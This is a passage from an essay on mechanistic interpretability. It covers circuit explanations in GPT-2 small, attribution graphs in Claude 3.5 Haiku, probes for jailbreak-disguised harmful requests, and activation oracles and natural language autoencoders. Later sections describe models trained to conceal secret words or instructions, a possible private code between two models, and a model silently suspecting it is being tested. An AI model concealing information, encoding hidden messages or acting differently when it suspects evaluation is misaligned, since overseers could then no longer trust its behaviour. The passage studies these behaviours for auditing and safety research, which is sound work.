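Removing either part alone has no effect on the network, so a researcher who tests one part at a time will discard both. Testing faithfulness doesn't help much either, because {*p*} gets a perfect score. But {*p*} fails on completeness in the second row, where the network still scores 4 without *p* and the circuit scores 0. The circuit {*p*, *q*} matches the network in every row. It is also minimal, since removing *p* makes a difference of 4 once *q* is gone, and removing *q* makes the same difference once *p* is gone.

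So these criteria handle redundancy well, at least in a case this small, but it's less clear that they follow the 1-causal ideal in doing so. Strevens considers a version of his example where the sultan's mother stands ready with a second cannonball in case the prince misses. The prince's throw still passes the removal test, on a list that doesn't mention her. But she isn't a cause, because any list on which her ball broke the jar would have to include the false claim that she threw it. By the same reasoning, a head that does nothing unless the name movers are missing is not a cause of "Mary" in an ordinary run, and a 1-causal explanation should leave it out.

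The parts *p* and *q* are more like another of Strevens's cases, in which two guards throw their scimitars at the same moment and both hit an intruder in the heart. Once we remove the unnecessary detail, the list includes the fact that a scimitar struck the heart, but not which one. Strevens thinks this explains why people hesitate to call either throw the cause.

Circuit completeness therefore requires more than the 1-causal ideal does, if the phenomenon is the network's normal output. The two standards match if the phenomenon is broader, such as the network's ability to find the right name even when some of its heads fail. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 small learned this robustness from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. Which phenomenon to choose depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour has to know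 about the backup heads, which mostly don't matter for explaining why the network just wrote "Mary".

It is hard to avoid the choice by describing the parts more abstractly, as "heads that copy the remaining name", because the backup heads are a mixed group. Four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend mainly to "John". Strevens allows a single description to cover different processes only if they are similar enough at the level of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gives no systematic way to decide when they are. Two rocks that arrive at a bottle a moment apart have to count as different, while aircraft wings made of different materials count as alike. Interpretability researchers also lack a systematic way to decide when heads are similar enough to share a description.

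The full circuit also failed its hardest test. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups, and subsets they built one part at a time to maximize the gap. The random subsets and whole groups produced only small gaps. The third method produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, and the short circuit did about as badly. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what those heads had in common.

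### What the replacement value decides

Ablation with an average hid part *a* in the small network, and it will always hide a part whose activity never varies. Suppose the score is

max(0, *p* + *r* − 3)

where *p* is 1 and *r* is 3 on every input. The score is then 1. If a researcher sets *r* to zero, the score drops to 0 and *r* looks essential. If the researcher replaces *r* with its average, which is 3, nothing changes and *r* looks irrelevant.

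Wang and colleagues used averages, partly because setting heads to zero gave noisy results and partly because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of a network may rely on a steady input from earlier ones. An average removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what stays the same, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

This is another departure from Strevens. If one replaced the gravity acting on the prince's cannonball with the average gravity over many throws in the same courtyard, the jar would still break, so gravity would appear to make no difference, but Strevens counts it as a cause. Averages do suit the researchers' question, though. They wanted to know why the network outputs "Mary" rather than "John", and something that is the same in every sentence can't explain that.

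The choice of sentences to average over also matters. Every test sentence repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is a duplicate, and the heads that detect duplicates would seem less important than they are. Wang and colleagues sensibly averaged over sentences with three different names instead. As a result, the circuit explains how the network handles a repeated name, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

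### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even researchers who agree on all these choices may find different circuits. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. In a network that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as an arrangement of logic gates in more than 500 ways. Some of this ambiguity arises because XOR itself can be computed in different ways. "Either one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" describe different computations with the same results. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the finding as a many-to-many relationship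 between algorithms and circuits.

The series *Which Circuit is it?* (2026) also uses toy networks, some small enough for researchers to catalogue every possible subcircuit and modify each one carefully. This isn't feasible for larger networks because they have too many subcircuits. Ten parts have 1,023 non-empty subsets, while the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

Some of the competing circuits may pass only because the tests are weak. In the example with *p* and *q*, both {*p*} and {*q*} reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but they fail the test of circuit completeness, which {*p*, *q*} passes. Evidence from inside the network can also separate explanations that behaviour alone can't. Sun and Toneva wrote six methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting. They made 100 networks for each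 method, all with an accuracy of at least 96 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of the networks' internal activity was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. However, they knew in advance which method each network was made for, and they compared whole networks rather than rival circuits within one.

If several circuits remain after the best available tests, a researcher who follows the 1-causal ideal can settle for describing what they have in common, as Strevens does with the scimitars. "Some head copies the name that occurs only once" could be true of all of them, and it would still explain why the network wrote "Mary". But many researchers look for a circuit to learn which weights to edit, and this description wouldn't identify them.

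### Rice's objection

All of this assumes that one can separate a network's main causes from everything else. Collin Rice thinks philosophers of science make this kind of assumption too readily. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019), he argues against what he calls the decompositional strategy, the view that a model can explain if it distorts only what is irrelevant. The defence of toy networks relies on this view, and Rice includes Weisberg and Strevens among its supporters. It requires dividing a system into relevant and irrelevant features and a model into accurate and inaccurate parts.

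Rice's first example is the ideal gas law. Physicists derive it by assuming, among other things, that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and have statistically independent velocities. The statistical method behind the law depends on these assumptions. If we remove them to see which accurate part of the model produces the result, the mathematics no longer applies and we have no derivation left to examine.

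He also discusses the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. If two variants of a gene have frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, the model predicts that 49 percent of the population will have two copies of the more common variant, 42 percent will have one of each, and 9 percent will have two copies of the rarer one. The model assumes an infinitely large population with no selection, mutation or migration. Real populations are finite, so chance always affects their gene frequencies. The model therefore distorts a factor that makes a difference, but biologists still learn from it.

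The inaccurate part of a circuit explanation is the assumption that every head outside the circuit sends its average signal. Following Rice, one could suspect that the heads inside the circuit play their supposed roles only when this assumption holds. The backup heads support this suspicion, because their behavior depends on whether the name movers are present.

The best reply uses Rice's own test, which is to remove the idealization and see whether the supposedly accurate part survives. This is easy with a network, though impossible with the ideal gas law. A researcher can restore the real activity of every head and check that the name movers still attend to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues established most of the heads' roles in the otherwise intact network, before they scored the circuit on its own. They could also measure the discrepancy the idealization introduced, which was 0.46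 out of 3.56.

Rice calls decomposition convenient when it works and denies only that it usually does. Whether it works for networks therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to the next. In GPT-2 small, the separation holds up fairly well on ordinary sentences. It holds up much less well on the combinations of heads that gave a gap of 3.09, where Rice's description of parts whose contributions can't be studied in isolation seems about right.

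### Networks trained to have small circuits

If the causes in ordinary networks are too entangled, one can try to train networks in which they aren't. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced every activation outside it with its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well.

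In one task, the network has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit is small enough to draw by hand. It is sufficient for the task, and deleting it makes the network fail.

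Without that last check, a search for the smallest circuit could easily return an incomplete one. In the network with *p* and *q*, it would return one part and miss the other. Deleting the returned part would leave the behaviour intact, which would show that the circuit was incomplete.

For the sparse networks themselves, this is probably the closest anyone has come to the 1-causal ideal in a language model. The circuits include neurons as well as attention heads, and a person can follow every step from input to output. But Gao and colleagues achieved this largely by training new networks that are easier to understand, rather than by explaining existing ones.

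The comparison is a little unfair because companies choose which networks to build, while nobody chose how old forests grew. If a company deployed a sparse network, that network would be the right target and the objection would no longer apply. This isn't realistic yet. Sparse networks take far more computing power to train and run than ordinary networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also found that forcing more weights to zero made the networks easier to interpret but less capable, although larger networks improved the trade-off.

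They have another idea for explaining ordinary networks, with only preliminary results so far. They train a sparse network alongside an existing one, with connections that translate each network's activity into the other's. Changing a readable part of the sparse network then produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one. The sparse network would serve as an explanation of the ordinary network and would have to pass the same tests as any other circuit, including a search for backups it leaves out.

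## Explanations of one task or one prompt

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing a name covers one task. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic narrowed the target much further, to a single word of output on a single prompt. The diagrams they published are about as sparse as a minimal circuit, even though including everything seems more realistic with a target that small.

### A smaller target or fewer causes

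Narrowing the target doesn't change the ideal. An ecologist who wants a complete description of one beech tree still has to include every leaf. But a complete account of a narrow target and a core-causes account of a broad one can look the same when written down.

Suppose that in the earlier network, whose output is 10*a* + 2*b* + 0.1*c*, *b* and *c* seem to switch on only for long sentences. One researcher studies short sentences and wants to leave nothing out. Since *b* and *c* are off, the output is 10*a*, and the researcher's diagram is a single arrow from *a* to the output. Another researcher studies sentences of every length and wants to include only the primary causes of an output above 5. This researcher's diagram is also a single arrow from *a* to the output.

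If someone finds that the explanation omits *c*, which is on for a few short sentences, the researcher who wants a complete account has to add it, even though it contributes only 0.1. The researcher who wants primary causes can ignore it. Neither has to change anything for a long sentence where *b* adds 2. The first researcher's target excludes long sentences, and the second can ignore the extra 2 because it never decides whether the output exceeds 5.

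### Building a replacement network

Anthropic's method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, starts with a readable substitute for a network's neurons. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones:

predicted neuron output at layer *ℓ* = sum of what the active features in layers 1 to *ℓ* contribute to layer *ℓ*

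Training penalizes both prediction errors and total activity, much as in a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. Its normalized prediction error was 21.7 percent.

Letting features skip layers makes explanations shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced one another, and if the original network does this too, the shorter explanation omits it.

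The researchers then replaced the neurons with the transcoder and left the attention layers unchanged. They compared the resulting replacement network with the original, an 18-layer research network, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The two networks had the same most likely next token half the time.

The transcoder's approximation of the network isn't close enough to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt. They run the original network, record the gap between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token, and add those gaps back as constants. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The local version then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

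The added constants, called error terms, represent whatever the neurons computed that the features do not capture. Nobody can interpret them or trace their origins. The method guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

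### Tracing influence and pruning the graph

Once attention is fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

In an attribution graph, edges run from features, prompt tokens or error terms to other features or possible next tokens. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which has to pass a threshold before the feature becomes active.

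Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. Suppose a feature gets 75 percent of its input from the prompt and 25 percent from an error term, and the output gets 80 percent of its input from that feature and 20 percent from another error term. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt, here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The *graph completeness score* gives partial credit. It averages the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

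(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

In one published graph for the 18-layer network, the replacement score was 0.61 and graph completeness was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores on the same prompt were 0.37 and 0.78.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which to keep, the researchers scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and sum over the paths. By default they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and then remove weak edges in a similar way. This usually cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the effect of different thresholds:

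| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They describe the default as arbitrary. They set it by hand to keep the important paths in a graph that a person could read.

Finally, they group similar features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for the acronym. The published diagrams usually show only a few such groups. Nobody measured how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams are designed to omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about math.

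### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the network correctly completes with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, by way of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between the two cities.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, and this group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". Direct edges also connect Dallas to Austin.

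After settling on the labels and groups, the researchers tested the two-step route by changing features in the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the network named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the network answered "Sacramento".

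This is good evidence that the network uses an intermediate step. If it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the capital of California. But the experiment doesn't show how much each route contributes to the ordinary answer, because the interventions were stronger than anything in a normal run. To suppress a group, the researchers usually had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value, since zero often changed too little.

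Some of the other confirmations are weaker than they look, because the researchers' method of intervening makes the direct effects of one feature on another nearly certain to match the graph. The informative results are the indirect effects and the final output. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but the errors grew over later layers.

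Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many of the failures occur because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the network answers "B" because it draws on the option marked B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Other failures come from the error terms. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the network refused.

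### A replication on a known mechanism

A method for discovering mechanisms is easier to judge on a task where researchers already know part of the answer. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features.

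Goodfire's researchers built a graph for the sentence about 1711, picked out its most influential features, and observed them on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years. Several features promoted larger numbers. In ordinary text, these features tended to be active just before a large number, and in one case before a date in Roman numerals.

Other features fitted the earlier account less well. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized entry than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires. An unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases like "pros and cons".

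Goodfire suggests that choosing features from several prompts might have removed some of these distractors and left a circuit closer to the 2023 one. That seems plausible, but whether these features are distractors depends on the target. A complete account of the answer for 1711 has to include the feature for 11, while an account of how GPT-2 small compares years in general can probably leave it out. The replication supports the claim that the method finds relevant features, but it can't show whether the odd features belong to GPT-2 small or only to the transcoder.

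### Two ideals in one method

Attribution graphs get mixed results on the four questions from the working test. Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as an account that holds for every input and whose parts and connections people can interpret, and they write that their own work falls short of it. But in the case studies, success means finding the crux of a computation, which describes the 1-causal ideal well.

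Their scores favour completeness. An error term or a pruned node lowers the score because it is unexplained, whether or not it made a difference to the answer. In the acronym example, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowers graph completeness by 0.29, even though the smaller graph might contain every primary cause.

They also treat missing attention circuits as a serious defect. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists a later Fudan University project called "Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention", so other researchers are trying to fill that gap. With more computing power, Anthropic could also train larger transcoders, which would reduce the error terms, though with diminishing returns.

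Some pruning is done only to make the graph easier to read, even though it looks like the opposite tendency. Researchers would presumably prune less if they had better tools for reading large graphs, so this kind of pruning is closer to Galilean idealization than to minimalist idealization. Leaving out the features that indicate a math problem is different. They help explain why the network outputs a number at all, but not why it outputs 95 for 36 + 59, and a faster computer wouldn't make them more relevant to that question. The full graph therefore seems to follow completeness for a very narrow target, and the diagram drawn from it follows the 1-causal ideal.

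### What narrow inputs hide

One objection to narrow targets is that they hide the difference between mechanisms that behave the same on the chosen inputs but differently on others. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, presents a small causal model with two inputs that are always equal in the cases under study. Intuitively, only one of them causes the output, but the post argues that causal theories of interpretability miss this difference.

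Suppose a simpler network copies *x*₁ to the output and ignores *x*₂, and a researcher runs it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The explanation "the output copies *x*₂" then predicts the output correctly every time. The input (1, 0) would expose the mistake, but it lies outside the target. A commenter on the post thought narrow explanations were acceptable if they stated their conditions, in this case *x*₁ = *x*₂. The reply was that such a condition is enough for correct predictions but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

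The reply is right about this case, but attribution graphs are in a better position because researchers also intervene on the model. The Sacramento experiment goes beyond the original target, since no ordinary prompt about Dallas activates the features for California in place of those for Texas. However, the researchers kept attention fixed during their interventions, so they would not have seen a backup mechanism that works by redirecting attention.

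Features can also have roles that a single prompt doesn't reveal. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for finding the capital but could matter a lot in a legal question. In the addition problem, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature at work in an academic citation, where the network had to work out the year a journal volume was published from the volume number. When they replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Deleting the feature to stop a network from doing sums might therefore also damage its citations.

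A defender of narrow targets can reply that some safety questions concern a single incident. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues traced the error to features that signal a known answer. These features were weakly active, apparently because the network recognized Karpathy's name, and they suppressed other features that lead it to decline. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features strongly enough, the network declined to name a paper. An investigator who wants to know why this one error happened doesn't need an account of every false citation.

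I expect that defence to work best for short incidents with one decisive word. In 2025 the method could handle prompts of only about a hundred tokens, and each graph explained a single output token. It also had trouble explaining why a network didn't do something, because the graphs show only active features. Explaining one prompt may therefore require a second for contrast. To find the suppressed features in the case of false citations, the researchers compared questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin.

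### From one prompt to others

A graph confirmed by interventions supports the claim that the network contains a certain mechanism and used it at least once. A single case can be enough to refute a general claim. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a rhyme for "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before it began the second line, and changing those features changed the line. This disproves the view that language models never prepare for a word in advance.

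The graph of one poem doesn't show how common the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. When they inserted such features into 25 other poems, the network ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. These results from additional poems support a broader claim.

Part of an explanation carries over to other prompts automatically. Some of the influence between two features passes directly from one to the other, through a weight that is the same for every prompt. If both features are active on another prompt, that part of the edge between them will have the same sign, and its size will depend only on how active the source feature is. The part that passes through attention can change with every prompt, and so can the error terms. All of this holds for the replacement network, and researchers have to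 test each time whether it also holds for the original network.

Similar prompts may also use different features. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed independent of language, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. They also collected twelve prompts that the network completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. These counts probably understate how much the prompts have in common, because the network may do much the same thing each time while the transcoder divides one general feature into many specific ones.

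In safety audits, attribution graphs, like lists of features, are more useful for finding a danger than for ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues think an audit that finds nothing is only very modest evidence that the network is not dangerous.

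## Maxout: prediction and monitoring without a full account

The maxout ideal ranks descriptions by the accuracy and precision of their output. A company that wants to check every conversation may take the same attitude toward a monitor, not caring how it reaches its verdicts as long as they are right. The company needs a quick verdict on each conversation, while an investigator with one incident to explain has time to trace its causes.

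Maxout has a demanding fidelity rule and almost no inclusion rule. Weisberg leaves open how scientists achieve the accuracy. They can model every cause in detail, or fit a formula to a large body of data and refit it as more data arrive. Under this ideal he accepts black-box models, which predict very well for reasons nobody knows, and he grants that they may not explain anything. For example, an ecologist could train a program on old aerial photographs to predict where gaps will open in a beech forest without learning anything about the storms that cause them.

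### Which output to maximize

One output researchers might want is a prediction of what a network will do. A copy of the network, run with the same random choices, already predicts this perfectly. Prediction is therefore a research problem only when running a copy is too slow or too dangerous, or when nobody has the input yet.

The other is a judgement about whether the network has some property, such as an intent to deceive or a suspicion that someone is testing it. Running a copy doesn't settle that, so researchers have to find out in some other way which networks were deceiving and when. For some properties, nobody can be sure of a single case. Under maxout, monitors are ranked by accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, so two deception monitors can't be ranked if there are no known cases to compare them on.

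### How a probe works

The usual tool for such judgements is a probe. A researcher collects text that has the property and text that lacks it, runs both through the network and records the activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with a network of three neurons. If their average activations on text about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), those numbers define a direction for cats. The researcher can then score new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number and adding the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.665 and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

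More often, researchers fit the numbers to labelled examples:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The researchers then score the probe on examples they held back.

The choice of score matters a great deal when the property is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a probe catches 95 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are correct, and it classifies 99.0 percent of all conversations correctly. A rule that calls every conversation harmless has a higher accuracy, 99.99 percent, but catches none of the harmful ones. Maxout doesn't specify how bad a missed case is compared with a false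 alarm, so anyone who follows it has to decide that first.

### Sparse autoencoders against probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to test whether sparse autoencoders were worth the effort researchers had put into them. They reasoned that nobody has a list of a network's true features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against, and that such a list might not even exist. But if dictionaries were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should help with something now. So the team looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability.

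They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get a network to comply. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The training set had 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful and ordinary prompts. A harder test set had 3,850 examples from different sources, with different disguises. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two others only in the test. The team also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The test set had its own versions of this trick, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

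The team expected probes that used the dictionaries to do better on the harder set. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few dictionary entries is less likely to do this, and if those entries match concepts the network uses, the probe should generalize better to new disguises.

Instead, ordinary linear probes did best, with nearly perfect results even on the new disguises. A probe on a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 entries could, and it did well on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse on the harder set. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did significantly worse on the new disguises.

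That last result suggests that the dictionary discards information about harmful intent, which is a defect by the completeness ideal as well as by maxout. The other results are harder to interpret. Harmful intent may not be one of the network's basic concepts, and the probe may combine many others. In that case, the dictionary could be a fair account of the network and still be a poor detector. The team recognized this possibility but thought that, whatever the reason, the result counted against sparse autoencoders as a practical tool.

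One could also object that the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few readable concepts. If that is false, even a perfect dictionary might have lost the comparison.

The target was also unusual because the label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the network complied with the request. The probe therefore used the network to judge the user. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much that probes on untrained networks sometimes do well too, since a good detector of harmful requests is useful whatever the network has learned.

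Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify changing course. Other groups had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that probes on dictionary entries occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and keep the existing ones as tools. The autoencoders had helped the team notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed this difference before comparing probes, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since the ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on the brackets.

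### The pragmatic vision

By December 2025 the change went beyond one method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others on the team described a pivot from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. They planned to choose problems that suited their skills and to measure progress by experiment.

The main device is the proxy task, which researchers can score today and which stands in for a safety goal they can't yet test. Some projects start from a proxy task, while others start from curiosity, with a time limit, and use a proxy task at the end to check that the findings are real. The post also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods such as prompts and probes first and inventing something more complex only when those fail. This preference for simple tools has little to do with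 the simplicity ideal, since a simple tool can produce a very complicated account of a network.

Two of the reasons are about evidence. The first is how complex methods have performed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet network that could tell when it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour, had been more effective there than complex methods. The second reason is that measures internal to the field can mislead. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* had argued that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear that researchers understand networks any better. Nanda had also lost confidence in the alternative. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

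An opposing post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that a method judged only against simple baselines survives if it beats them, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. A team could in principle score understanding and usefulness separately, but the author thinks the usefulness score displaces the other. Leo Gao has a similar worry about safety methods that work for unknown reasons. The objection is fair to maxout as an evaluative ideal, but less clearly fair to the DeepMind program, which leaves room for curiosity and whose planned work included interpreting networks that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

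### Activation oracles

A probe answers only one question, and someone has to collect labelled examples to train it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another network's activations in ordinary English.

The oracle starts as a copy of the network under study. A researcher runs that network on some text, takes activations from a middle layer and inserts them into a prompt for the oracle, followed by a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder in the prompt, the oracle's own activation *h* becomes

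*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the inserted activation. The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, so activations from different sources arrive at a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the hidden instructions a network has received. The second consists of yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. In the third, the oracle gets activations from a stretch of text and produces the words before or after it, a task that needs no labels. Training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics chip for an 8-billion-weight network.

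They tested the oracles on networks trained to conceal information. In one test, 20 networks had learned to give hints about a word such as "moon" without using it. The oracle, which had not been trained on activations from these altered networks, named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method based on a network's internals. In another test, a network followed encoded instructions that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59 percent against 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. Across four such auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every internal method, and on three they also matched or beat the best method of any kind, including simple prompting.

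These results are good by the standard of maxout, at least relative to competing methods, but an oracle that names the right word 21 percent of the time is usually wrong. It also doesn't indicate when it is guessing, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly accept that a user gets an answer without the reasoning behind it, and so can't examine a mechanism in detail or build a cumulative understanding of the network.

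Scores can also mislead because an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such an oracle could score as well as one that really interprets activations, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out with networks that had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people. The text contained only a name, and the oracle had to supply, say, the person's favourite food. Oracles for the three open-weight networks were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. Some of the information must therefore have come from inside the network, though the oracles did not recover very much of it.

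### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle depends on questions whose answers researchers already know. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They trained two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs *z*, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

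‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require *z* to be readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. A researcher who cared only about the score would have had no reason to object. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted explanations that people could read, so they first trained both models on ordinary summaries, and during the main training they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. They got the summaries by asking another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases into the result.

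They tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method's most persuasive success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning that the user's first language was really Russian, well before the answer began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It's hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led them to the faulty data.

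They also used the autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, no response stated any suspicion. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

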